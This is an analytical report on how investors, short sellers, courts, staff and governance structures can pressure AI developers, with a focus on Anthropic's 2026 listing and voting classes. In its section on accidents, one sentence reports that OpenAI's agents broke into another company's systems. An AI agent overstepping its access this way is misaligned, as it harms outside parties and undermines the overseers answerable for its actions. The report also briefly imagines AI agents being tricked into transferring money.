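The AI coalition has kept growing, perhaps because the largest American managers never joined. Its usual requests are also fairly safe, since publishing a policy does not reduce competition. If investors who own Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft jointly asked all four to delay their next models, the request would look much more like the conduct in the coal allegations. Investors who fear a reckless race between labs might still want a joint delay, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others.

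### Whether quiet engagement achieves more than votes

Supporters of private talks argue that managers speak more freely without an audience and can change course without appearing to lose. The coalition's record gives this argument some support, since nineteen companies published principles, while no AI proposal appears to have passed at a large American company.

Both sides of a private meeting have reason to exaggerate what it achieved. The investor wants to show clients that it is active, and the company wants to look responsive. Outsiders can check a claim only if the investor published its request beforehand and the company's answer is public. The World Benchmarking Alliance has gone further than most by naming the companies that did not respond, though its broad definition of a response shows how response figures can easily make results look better than they are.

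Investors may also put too little effort into the talks. UAO Research (2026) argues that improving one company matters little to an owner that holds thousands. Index managers have even less incentive because they earn only a small fee on their clients' gains. If engagement raised the value of a $4.4 trillion company by 0.1%, clients who owned 7% of it would gain $308 million, but their manager, charging a yearly fee of 0.05%, would earn only about $154,000 more a year. The Norwegian fund would keep its own gain of more than $50 million, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for engagement staff.

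Private talks seem to be the better method when a company is willing to hold them, as Microsoft is. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, investors have had little to gain by keeping their concerns private, and a shareholder proposal at least requires the board to publish a response.

### Catastrophic risk

None of these investors has published a specific expectation about catastrophic risk from AI. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho come closest, writing of "severe and uncharted risks" and calling for effective human oversight and control, with "additional controls" on systems that could pose particularly severe risks to people, society or business. They don't define those risks, describe the controls, or mention losing control of a model or its use to build weapons. The coalition's questions about vetoes and red-teaming would help an investor worried about a disaster, but the coalition frames them as matters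 of ethics and human rights. SOC Investment Group acknowledges that the risks are "perhaps existential", yet its 2027 proposals are about return on investment.

The Norwegian fund has an unusually strong financial reason to make its expectations on AI more precise. If an AI accident wiped $1 trillion off the value of other listed companies, the fund would lose about $15 billion, whatever happened to the developer's own shares. A shareholder could quote the fund's sentence on additional controls in a proposal asking a developer which controls it applies to its most capable models. The fund would then have to decide whether the developer's existing disclosure left a significant gap.

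## Short sellers as a check on what AI companies disclose

Short sellers profit when an AI developer's problems come to light, while Norway's sovereign fund and other long-term owners lose money. Short sellers therefore have a strong reason to look for false statements and publicise them. Since 2023 they have accused several AI-related companies of misleading investors, and later events supported some of the accusations but not others. Short sellers have much less reason to investigate safety claims, because a false one may cost the company nothing for years.

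### The steps of a short campaign

Unlike most short sellers, who trade quietly, an activist short seller publishes its case, usually after months of research. Hindenburg Research, an American firm, spent three months investigating the server maker Super Micro. It interviewed former senior employees and read court and customs records, according to the opening of its report as reposted by Hedge Fund Alpha.

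A short seller borrows shares through a broker, often from an index fund, and sells them. It owes the lender shares rather than money, so if the price falls, it can buy the same number back for less, return them and keep the difference. It pays the lender a fee until it returns the shares. Some short sellers instead buy put options, which give them the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. A put buyer can lose no more than the price paid for the option.

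After shorting the stock, the short seller publishes a report and discloses its position. If other investors believe the report, they sell, and the short seller buys back the shares ("covers"), sometimes within hours.

A company targeted by a short seller's report usually denies everything within a day or two, and may hire lawyers to investigate the short seller. If the charges concern its accounts, the auditor may ask for more evidence and the board may appoint independent directors to examine the charges. Shareholders who bought before the share price fell often sue, as Microsoft's did in 2026 after disappointing results. Regulators may open an inquiry, which can take years. The short seller has usually taken its profit or loss before anyone establishes whether the report was right.

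### Why the fall must be quick and large

Suppose a short seller spends $500,000 investigating a company, then borrows 100,000 shares and sells them at $100 each, for $10 million. The shares are scarce, so the lender charges a fee of 30% a year. The table shows four possible results in millions of dollars. For simplicity, the fee is based on the original $10 million, though in practice it changes with the share price.

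| Share price | Gain or loss on shares | Borrowing fee | Research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% in a week | +2.00 | −0.06 | −0.50 | +1.44 |
| Falls 5% in a week | +0.50 | −0.06 | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| Falls 20% over a year | +2.00 | −3.00 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Rises 50% in three months | −5.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −6.25 |

The price falls in three of the four cases, but the short seller makes money in only one.

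A rise in the share price can also force a short seller out before it can be proved right. If it sold $10 million of borrowed shares at $100 each, an American broker would typically hold that money plus a $5 million deposit, and want the total to stay above 130% of what the shares are worth. Once the price passes about $115, the $15 million is no longer enough. At $150, the short seller would have to add $4.5 million, or the broker could buy back the shares at the short seller's expense. When many short sellers have to buy at once, they push the price up further, which traders call a short squeeze.

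CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers, became expensive to short soon after it listed in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that few of its shares were available to trade and that short sellers had borrowed about 8.4% of those, compared with an average of 2–5% for American companies. The share price more than tripled within about three months. IHS Markit put investors' earnings from lending out CoreWeave shares at $310.6 million in the second quarter, including $266.3 million in June, and short sellers paid most of the total.

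Shares in Alphabet or Microsoft cost very little to borrow, because index funds have so many to lend. But a short seller's report is unlikely to lower the share price of a company that size by 20% in a week. Activist short sellers have mostly chosen smaller companies whose shares rose with the AI boom.

### Accusations about the accounts

Hindenburg published a 19,000-word report on Super Micro on 27 August 2024. The report alleged accounting manipulation, evasion of sanctions and undisclosed dealings with related parties, according to Fortune (2024). Nasdaq had temporarily delisted Super Micro in 2018 for failing to file accounts. The company's shares fell 2.6% on the day of the report. They fell 19% the next day, when Super Micro delayed its annual report to assess its internal controls, according to CMC Markets. The company told reporters that it "does not comment on rumors and speculation"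 (ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*).

Hindenburg was not the only cause of what followed. The auditor, Ernst & Young, had already raised concerns about governance and controls with the board's audit committee that July. Ernst & Young resigned in October, saying it was unwilling to be associated with management's accounts, and the shares fell by about a third. In December a special committee reported that it had found no misconduct by managers. A new auditor accepted the accounts in February 2025 without a restatement, but the company disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls. Hindenburg was therefore right that the controls were poor, but the review did not support its larger accusation that the accounts were manipulated. The new auditor's acceptance of the accounts does not resolve the separate sanctions charge.

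Hindenburg did better with iLearningEngines, an AI software company it attacked the same week (Schwartz, 2024, *Short seller Hindenburg takes aim at AI hype, sinks two companies’ stocks*). Hindenburg alleged that an unnamed partner behind most of the company's revenue was an undisclosed related party. The company filed for bankruptcy that December.

Kerrisdale Capital had less success with C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. On 4 April 2023 it published a letter to C3.ai's auditor, Deloitte, accusing the company of "highly aggressive accounting" to hide a deterioration in its business (Bloomberg Law's *C3.ai Plunges After Short-Seller Alleges Accounting Issues* (2023)). The specific points included:

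- a growing amount of revenue that C3.ai had recorded but not yet billed,
- confusing figures for Baker Hughes, its largest customer and a related party, and
- running costs classified as research, which made gross profit look higher.

Nanalyze's *C3 Stock Falls on Accounting Challenges* (2023) lists the accounting allegations against C3.ai and notes that the company's financial year ended on 30 April. The short seller's letter was shrewdly timed, because Deloitte was about to begin its yearly audit and would find the allegations hard to ignore.

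C3.ai's shares fell 38% in two days after Kerrisdale published its letter. The company's chief executive, Tom Siebel, said the letter contained "not a word of truth" (Bloomberg's *C3.ai CEO Calls Short-Seller Report ‘Stock Price Manipulation’* (2023)), and C3 AI (2023) accused Kerrisdale of publishing it to push the price down and profit. Six weeks later the company announced quarterly revenue of up to $72.4 million, when analysts had expected $71.3 million (C3 AI (2023)). By mid-June the shares were above their price before the letter. The revenue figures do not refute Kerrisdale's main charge, which concerns how C3.ai records its sales, but the company does not appear to have restated its accounts, so the charge remains unproven.

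### Accusations about the product and the business

AppLovin uses AI to place advertisements in mobile apps. Its shares fell 12% to $331 on 26 February 2025 after Culper Research and Fuzzy Panda Research accused it of fraudulent practices (Gülen, *AppLovin stock crashes 12%*, 2025). A month later, Muddy Waters alleged that AppLovin was collecting user identities from large platforms in apparent breach of their terms, and estimated that only 25–35% of the online sales AppLovin claimed to generate would not have happened without it. The shares fell another 20% in a day (MT Newswires, *AppLovin Shares Slump Thursday After Muddy Waters Issues Short Report*, 2025).

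AppLovin's chief executive replied that the critics did not understand the technology, and the company hired a lawyer to investigate them, NBC Philadelphia reported. Fuzzy Panda Research had predicted that Google would probably have to ban AppLovin's software from its app store. Google does not appear to have done so, and by September 2025 AppLovin's shares had more than doubled from their March low. Short sellers who believed the reports and held on lost heavily instead of covering in March at a large profit.

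Some of the charges against AppLovin remain unresolved. The press reported in October 2025 that the SEC was looking into the company's data collection, though an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing. Some later accusations were much weaker. A publisher called CapitalWatch linked AppLovin to the Prince Group, but AppLovin denied any ties and demanded a retraction, according to mobilegamer.biz's *AppLovin demands the retraction of fresh short seller claims*. Barchart later reported that short sellers had apologised, apparently over those claims.

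On 15 September 2025, the short seller Kerrisdale Capital criticised CoreWeave's economics more than its honesty, calling the company "an undifferentiated, heavily levered GPU rental scheme" (GPUs are the chips CoreWeave rents out). CoreWeave's shares rose that day because it had just announced that Nvidia would take its unsold capacity (*CoreWeave shares rise despite Kerrisdale Capital short report* (2025)).

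In October the short seller Jim Chanos argued that CoreWeave's investments earned almost no return, even if customers rented its chips for six or seven years, as its chief executive said they would (Benzinga's *Short Seller Jim Chanos Warns CoreWeave's GPU Economics Could Mean 0% Return* (2025)). The lifespan matters because a $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if it earns rent for six years, but $10,000 a year if it is obsolete after three.

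CoreWeave then lost $33 billion of market value in six weeks. Whelan (2025), in *CoreWeave 从市场宠儿惊人坠落,凸显 AI 泡沫担忧*, attributed the fall to construction delays, a failed merger, fears of an AI bubble and a short seller's criticism. The delays were real, but the short sellers' main claim is a forecast, and it can be tested only against the rents that older chips earn over the next few years.

### Bets against Anthropic

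No short seller appears to have published a full report on Anthropic by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is a complaint by Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. On 28 October he asked why Anthropic's prospectus, filed two days earlier, contained accounts only up to June, and called the omission very deliberate. He cited figures showing quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to 鲍, in *大空头Eisman质疑Anthropic"非常刻意"隐瞒最新财报，AI安全叙事遭遇信任危机*.

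The growth figures he quoted had already appeared in the press, so investors could take them into account. American rules also generally treat accounts as recent enough for about 135 days, so June figures were acceptable in an October prospectus, though they would have needed updating before the November listing.

Short sellers were active once Anthropic's shares began trading. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reported that bets against the company rose as the end of the period in which early holders may not sell approached. Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* found that bets against other AI companies were growing too. Rising short interest does not mean that anyone has discovered a false statement. Some investors short a share because they expect many holders to sell, or to offset the risk of another investment.

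### Whether short sellers find misconduct or invent it

*Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) examined companies that had misstated their accounts. Short selling rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. It was also associated with quicker discovery and less inflated share prices in the meantime. So short sellers seem to notice real fraud early. But because the study began with known cases of misconduct, it can't show how often short sellers' accusations are true.

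*Short and Distort* (Mitts 2020) examines 1,720 pseudonymous attacks published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall and then rebound sharply, a pattern Mitts attributes to manipulation by writers trading in options. He also found that writers who lost credibility switched to new names. Hindenburg and Muddy Waters, by contrast, publish under one name for years and lose future readers if they are often wrong. Reports from firms with a track record therefore deserve more weight than pseudonymous ones, and claims that anyone can check against the company's filings deserve the most.

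### The conviction of Andrew Left

Even a well-known short seller can mislead investors about its own trading. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, founder of Citron Research, of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four other counts. He made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by moving share prices with his commentary, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*.

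In one example, from November 2018, Left bet that Nvidia's share price would rise. He bought short-dated options, then announced that Citron was buying the shares, which were trading at about $144, and expected them to reach $165. Less than two hours later he sold everything he had bought before the announcement, at around $150, for a profit of at least $960,000. Levine (2026), in *Matt Levine's Money Stuff*, summed up the government's theory of Left's short bets as a pump-and-dump scheme in reverse.

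Prosecutors objected that Left told readers he might trade at any time when he already intended to close his positions quickly. They did not have to show that his research was false, and some of his targets ended up in trouble with regulators, as the law firm Fenwick points out. Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, thinks the judge's instructions on such half-truths were wrong because they drew on a case about what companies must tell investors when they sell shares, and Citron was not selling any (Celarier, in Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*).

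The judge scheduled sentencing for 31 August 2026, and Left intended to appeal. He also faces a civil suit by the SEC, which another judge refused to dismiss in April 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, expects the verdict against Andrew Left to scare short sellers "into silence" (Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*). Some investors in short-selling funds are waiting for the appeal before they commit more money. But short sellers can easily lower their risk of prosecution by saying plainly how they plan to trade. Muddy Waters now warns readers that it intends to start covering most of its position, "possibly all", when it publishes. Such a warning may make a report less persuasive, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing true findings.

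### Whether short sellers could police safety claims

A short seller would want to expose a false safety claim if the truth would quickly make the company less valuable. Suppose a lab tells banks that strangers cannot trick its AI agents into transferring money, and a short seller finds that they easily can. Banks might cancel their contracts within weeks, and the lab's shares would probably fall. The same applies if a lab hides test results that will force it to delay a product, or breaks a law that allows regulators to take a product off the market.

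Regulators have punished similar exaggerations about what AI products can do. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had said its AI eliminated the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants, when most orders needed human help. In these cases a regulator could compare a definite statement with what the product did at the time. "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is just as definite, but American courts often dismiss suits over statements as vague as "We are committed to safety."

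Short sellers care about harm to outsiders only if the company will have to pay for it. Volkswagen's cars emitted far more pollution than its official tests showed, which hurt people who breathed the air. When American regulators accused the company of cheating in September 2015, its shares lost about a third of their value within days, because the law would make it pay. Anyone who had shorted the shares beforehand would have made a large profit, yet the people who found the discrepancy were researchers working with a small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation.

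Short sellers can make only a tiny profit by exposing an understated risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a lab implies that the yearly chance of an accident that would wipe out its shareholders is one in 10,000, when it is really one in 1,000. Over ten years, the difference reduces the expected value of the shares by about 0.9%. Anthropic's shares fell 13% on 24 November with no clear cause, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). A short seller betting on a 0.9% fall would mostly be gambling on swings like that, and would also have to persuade other investors of a probability that nobody can measure well. If the disaster were bad enough, there might be no working market in which to close the position and collect the profit.

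Short sellers also have trouble getting evidence. They can test a released model like any customer, but only staff know how a lab tested an unreleased one, and trading on secrets leaked by staff may be illegal. An employee with proof that a lab has deceived investors may do better to report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

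Advocacy groups could make short selling more profitable by doing the research themselves. In the worked example, a short seller who didn't have to pay for the investigation would earn $440,000 from a 5% fall instead of losing money. But if a group shared its findings with a short seller in advance, the company could easily dismiss them as market manipulation, as C3.ai did with Kerrisdale's letter. The group would do better to publish its findings to everyone at once, take no money from traders, and let short sellers decide whether the findings are worth trading on.

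## Which pressure reaches a listed frontier lab

Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share, so a proposal would normally fail even if every public shareholder voted for it. Activist funds and advocacy filers therefore need the founders' agreement to win a shareholder vote. Without it, they have to apply pressure through the share price, the staff, the courts and Anthropic's need for money.

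### Who casts the votes at Anthropic

The founders' share is the only one in Class F and carries no right to profits. It belongs to a company whose members are the seven founders, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, as Wise noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Together, the Class A shares carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many Anthropic issues.

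Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits but almost never a vote. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally become Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A large sale by Amazon would therefore create many new votes but dilute only the voting power of other Class A holders.

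Outsiders hold less than 49.9% of the vote, because the founders own Class A shares too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million. Subtracting the non-voting shares of the partners and of Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund from the total leaves roughly 9 billion Class A shares. On that estimate, the founders have another 9% of the vote and everyone else has about 41%. If holders of 90% of the voting power took part, a new proposal would need about 15% of the outside vote to reach the 5% that protects it from exclusion the next year, similar to the share needed at Alphabet or Meta.

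The founders could lose control of a vote by disagreeing. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three against three over a proposal for a report on safety testing. If 60% of Class A votes were in favour, the proposal would pass with 60% of the total, though the result would still be advisory. A campaigner therefore has good reason to talk to the founders individually.

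The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of Anthropic's seven founders remain at the company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Class A holders would then decide general votes, but those votes fill only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four directors, though one of those seats needs further approval. The trust's right to elect directors has no expiry date, and the trustees choose their own successors. An activist fund that won all three seats open to it would still hold a minority of the board.

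Sources disagree about who can overrule the trust. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter that October and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the new prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees, who hold a separate class of stock that votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the trust's survival depends much more on Anthropic's staff than on investors who bought its shares on Nasdaq.

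### What a stake costs

Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, Anthropic's roughly 13.4 billion outstanding shares of all kinds were worth $1.3 trillion. The $2 trillion figure in press reports was evidently based on that morning's higher opening price and a count of about 18 billion shares, which included options and stock promised to staff and others.

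The table shows what a fund would have paid at the first-day close, assuming it could buy without moving the price.

| Stake | Class A shares | Cost | General votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sum as TCI's Alphabet stake | 62 million | $6bn | 0.3% |
| 1% of the company | 134 million | $13bn | 0.7% |
| 5% of Class A | 450 million | $44bn | 2.5% |
| 5% of the company | 668 million | $65bn | 3.7% |

TCI's $6 billion stake in Alphabet was about 0.5% of the company in 2022. That amount would have bought nearly the same proportion of Anthropic. A fund with 5% of Class A shares would have to file a Schedule 13D, but it would be unlikely to carry out any plans it disclosed.

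A fund could not have bought 5% of the company at $97, because most existing holders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 or 365 days. Bercea writes in *Anthropic IPO* that, apart from the shares sold in the offering, only up to 315 million were free to trade on the first day, and these belonged to staff, former staff and non-founder insiders. A 5% stake would have been nearly half of all the tradable shares. Building one should be easier in 2027, when holders become free to sell billions more shares.

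A fund can publish a letter without buying a large stake. Altimeter held only about $300 million of Meta stock when it wrote to Zuckerberg, and the financial press would cover a letter to Anthropic from a fund with a similar holding. But Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside owners, could not vote for the fund's demands even if they agreed with them.

### When a new shareholder could file a proposal

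People who bought Anthropic shares at the listing can first submit proposals under Rule 14a-8 on 19 November 2027, if they hold $25,000 of stock, about 258 shares at the first-day close. Their threshold falls to $15,000 in November 2028 and $2,000 in November 2029.

These buyers cannot file for a 2027 annual meeting. Whether they can file for 2028 depends on when Anthropic sends out its 2027 proxy statement, because the filing deadline falls 120 days before the anniversary of that date. If the statement goes out before about 18 March 2027, the deadline will pass before 19 November 2027, and they will have to wait for the 2029 meeting.

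The SEC plans to rescind the rule and may well do so before the first buyers qualify. Stan reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, but President Trump could veto any attempt to undo the rescission, so filers seem to have a better chance of reversing it in court.

### Pressure that needs no vote

Anthropic does not urgently need money from investors. It had $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and Zinner reports that the company expects to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments comes due in the year to September 2027.

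Anthropic's position is less comfortable after that year. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of commitments for computing power in the October prospectus, and the company's total commitments had reached about $900 billion by the final version in November. The largest contracts are with Google, a SpaceX subsidiary and Amazon, and some run into the 2030s. Anthropic will have to pay for most of this from future revenue or fundraising. Investors' influence through future fundraising is therefore small now but could become large if growth is slower than expected.

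Anthropic's compute commitments also give managers a reason to release products quickly, whatever shareholders want. Payments due in the first year average $5.9 billion a month, and delaying a model does not postpone them. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

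**Staff** can put pressure on a board because they can leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and pays them partly in shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it had the legal power to do so but could not run the company without its staff. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

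An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence that staff would side with investors against a safety measure. At Anthropic, some staff might instead threaten to leave if managers weakened a safety measure.

Even small investors can sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company knew it was false. The pension fund suing Microsoft, by contrast, must prove knowledge or recklessness. A specific false claim about how Anthropic tests its models could therefore be expensive if investors had relied on it in valuing the shares.

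Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce this duty if they together own at least $2 million of its stock, or about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first-day close. A congregation or small foundation could reach that threshold by joining with other shareholders. It would probably lose a case about the timing of a release, because judges defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. It would have a better chance if the board had never considered the release's dangers. An activist fund could sue on the same basis, arguing that directors had neglected shareholders' returns.

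**Analysts** influence the company through the forecasts that investors use to value it. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter "not good growth" because the company had been growing far faster before. A chief executive who faces questions about growth every three months may come to treat a delayed release as a missed forecast. Advocacy groups could suggest safety questions to analysts, who would be most likely to ask the ones that affect sales, such as whether a regulator could delay a product.

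### Whether cost pressure will dominate

Some people expect that investors in a listed lab will eventually demand lower costs, that managers will have to comply, and that safety work will be among the cuts.

Anthropic's investors currently have little reason to demand lower costs. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, over 12 times the figure a year earlier, and its operating loss was only $567 million. Stan gives a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but most of the net loss in the first half came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which layoffs could not have prevented.

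Most of the big costs are also hard to cut. Suppose each of the 5,300 employees costs $1 million a year, including shares. Dismissing a fifth of them, as Hohn wanted Alphabet to do, would save about $1.1 billion a year, or 1.5% of the contractual payments due in the first year. A fund that wanted larger savings would have to persuade Anthropic to renegotiate with its suppliers, several of which are also its shareholders.

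If investors did want cuts, they could not vote for them. They would have to rely on pressure from the share price, which seems to have worked at Meta in 2022 and would be most effective when Anthropic had to sell new shares.

Published science fell after activist campaigns, which is some evidence that managers under pressure would cut safety work, though it comes from much smaller companies. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, and many of them presumably care whether its models are secure and reliable. Their concern should protect some of its testing, but not research into dangers that customers don't ask about.

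The prediction fails for now because investors want growth more than savings. It would become much more plausible if growth slowed while payments for computing power kept rising.

### Whether control and competition decide everything

A sceptic could argue that neither kind of organised pressure matters, because the founders and the trust make the decisions, competitors set the pace, and shareholders have no influence.

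This argument is right about the votes, and probably about much of the pace. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks most such measures must cover the whole industry to work. He also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company with those beliefs will watch OpenAI and Google more closely than it watches a pension fund that holds its shares.

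Founders with 50.1% of the votes can reject every shareholder proposal, but they still depend on investors to buy new shares or lend the company money. Their own wealth is also at stake. At the first-day close, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $23 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but the rest would be worth nearly $5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much this influences them.

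It is also unclear who at Anthropic would decide to hold back a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. If the founders and the trust's directors disagreed, outside opinion might matter more than one would expect from the formal powers.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. That is plausible, but the same votes would also protect a decision to release models faster than investors thought wise. Founder control protects whatever the founders prefer, and in ten years their preferences may have changed or other people may hold those votes.

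The sceptic's position describes a growing lab with plenty of cash better than the other two do, but it leaves out the staff and the lenders, who can both refuse to cooperate.

### Whether an accident would strengthen oversight

Advocates of AI oversight can accept that they have little influence today and still expect to gain more after something goes wrong. An accident would give them evidence, more investors would support them, and the company would have to change.

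In votes so far, requests tied to a documented failure, such as Microsoft's missed surveillance data, have won far more support than general requests for board oversight. An accident at Anthropic would therefore probably raise outside support for a proposal about its controls.

But more support would not force a change. Roughly four-fifths of outside votes at Alphabet backed equal voting rights in 2026, but its founders kept their extra votes. After an accident at Anthropic, the trust would matter more than the annual meeting, because it can remove the directors it elects, who make up a majority of the board. Investors who wanted new leadership could write to the trustees, who would not need the founders' permission to act. It is uncertain whether they would act, since Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one built for AI safety.

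If an accident drove customers away and the share price fell, investors who cared only about returns would also become more insistent, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers billions of dollars a month. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and in September Altman postponed OpenAI's listing amid fears about AI safety. These events are consistent with the idea that safety problems can disrupt a lab's financial plans, but no organised shareholder campaign seems to have been involved.

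Oversight advocates would therefore probably gain influence after an accident, mostly through the courts, customers and the trust. How much they gained would depend on whether the accident cost Anthropic money.

### Three scenarios for Anthropic

If revenue grew by 20% a quarter for a year, it would reach about $35 billion a quarter, or $141 billion a year, twice the payments due in the year to September 2027. Payments will rise too, but investors would probably see the commitments as a bargain and ask for more computing power, and a fund calling for restraint would find few supporters.

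Shareholders who file proposals on oversight would do little better. Those who bought at the listing could not file before late 2027, and might have no failure to cite. Anthropic could easily afford more safety research, so the amount would depend on what the founders and the trust wanted and how closely competitors were following. Staff who had sold shares at high prices might become the most effective critics, because they could afford to resign over a decision they thought reckless.

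If the share price halved to $48.50, the company would be worth about $650 billion, and TCI's $6 billion would buy 0.9% of it. A fall on this scale is plausible, since the shares dropped below their $83 offer price within a week of listing.

Raising $50 billion at $97 a share would take about 515 million new shares, or 3.9% of those outstanding. If the price halved to $48.50, it would take twice as many. Shares granted to staff at the $83 offer price would have lost about 42% of their value, and Anthropic would have to grant more to keep its employees. Buyers from the offering would have lost $34.50 a share, or $39 billion if all of them had held on, and some would look for a false statement in the prospectus.

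Cost pressure would be strongest here, whether or not an activist fund got involved. Managers might cut research that no customer pays for. They might also delay new data centres, which could reduce risk, or shorten testing to release models and bring in revenue sooner, which would increase it. Safety-minded investors would do best to say which tests they consider essential, and to ask Anthropic to commit to them publicly, while it still has plenty of cash.

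**A serious safety incident.** Suppose criminals use a Claude model to shut down a large bank's payment systems for three days, and investigators find that Anthropic skipped a test it had promised to run. Other banks would suspend their contracts with Anthropic, and its shares would fall. If the promise was in the prospectus, investors who bought shares in the offering would have a strong legal case, and the trustees would have grounds to replace directors.

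Investors who care about returns and investors who care about safety might then want the same thing, because the banks would not come back until Anthropic proved it had fixed the problem. Pressure for oversight would be strong, and cost-focused shareholders would pay for the repairs.

If the victims were people who buy nothing from Anthropic, such as patients at hospitals in another country, its sales might barely fall. Many shareholders would lose little and want the next release on time. Whether Anthropic changed course would depend mainly on regulators, courts, staff and the trust. Large diversified owners such as Norway's fund would have a financial reason to object if the damage spread to other companies, but they could not outvote the founders.

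### SpaceX

Outside shareholders have fewer ways to influence the company at SpaceX than they do at Anthropic. SpaceX has no trust like Anthropic's, and Elon Musk's votes decide who sits on its board. As Texas law allows, SpaceX requires shareholders to hold a 3% stake to file a proposal or sue directors on the company's behalf. *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts SpaceX's value at listing at $1.765 trillion, which made that stake worth about $53 billion. At Anthropic, shareholders with $2 million in stock can sue over the public benefit duty.

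People who bought SpaceX shares at its listing will have held them for a year in June 2027, five months before Anthropic's first buyers reach that point. If Rule 14a-8 is still in force, one of them with $25,000 of stock could file a proposal and argue that the federal rule overrides the bylaws. Musk would defeat the proposal in any vote, but the company would have to include it in its proxy statement and would probably respond to it.

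Pressure that doesn't require a shareholder vote may also be weaker at SpaceX, because its rocket and satellite internet businesses can support its AI business. SpaceX also earns money from a competitor's growth through contracts worth up to $120.5 billion to supply Anthropic with computing power. Shareholders who want those payments to continue have a reason to hope that Anthropic does not slow down.

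### Microsoft and Amazon

Activist funds and shareholders who file proposals could both win a vote at Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder. But a fund would need tens of billions of dollars for even a 1% stake, and filers would have to roughly double the 26% of the vote they won in 2025.

Investors can also raise concerns about Anthropic indirectly through Microsoft, which owns non-voting Anthropic shares and has agreed to sell the lab at least $47.2 billion of computing capacity. Amazon, which, like Microsoft, has no controlling shareholder, held an Anthropic stake worth about $187 billion at the first-day close. Shareholders of either company could ask how its board assesses the risk of a serious accident at a lab the company supplies and partly owns.

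Neither company could use its Anthropic shares to vote for safer conduct, but either could ask for safety terms in its next contract. Amazon kept seven proposals off its 2026 ballot, so it might try to exclude a proposal to seek such terms as ordinary business. Filers could reply that a $187 billion investment is not routine.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has not yet listed. Its non-profit foundation holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Frazier found no equally explicit power at Anthropic.

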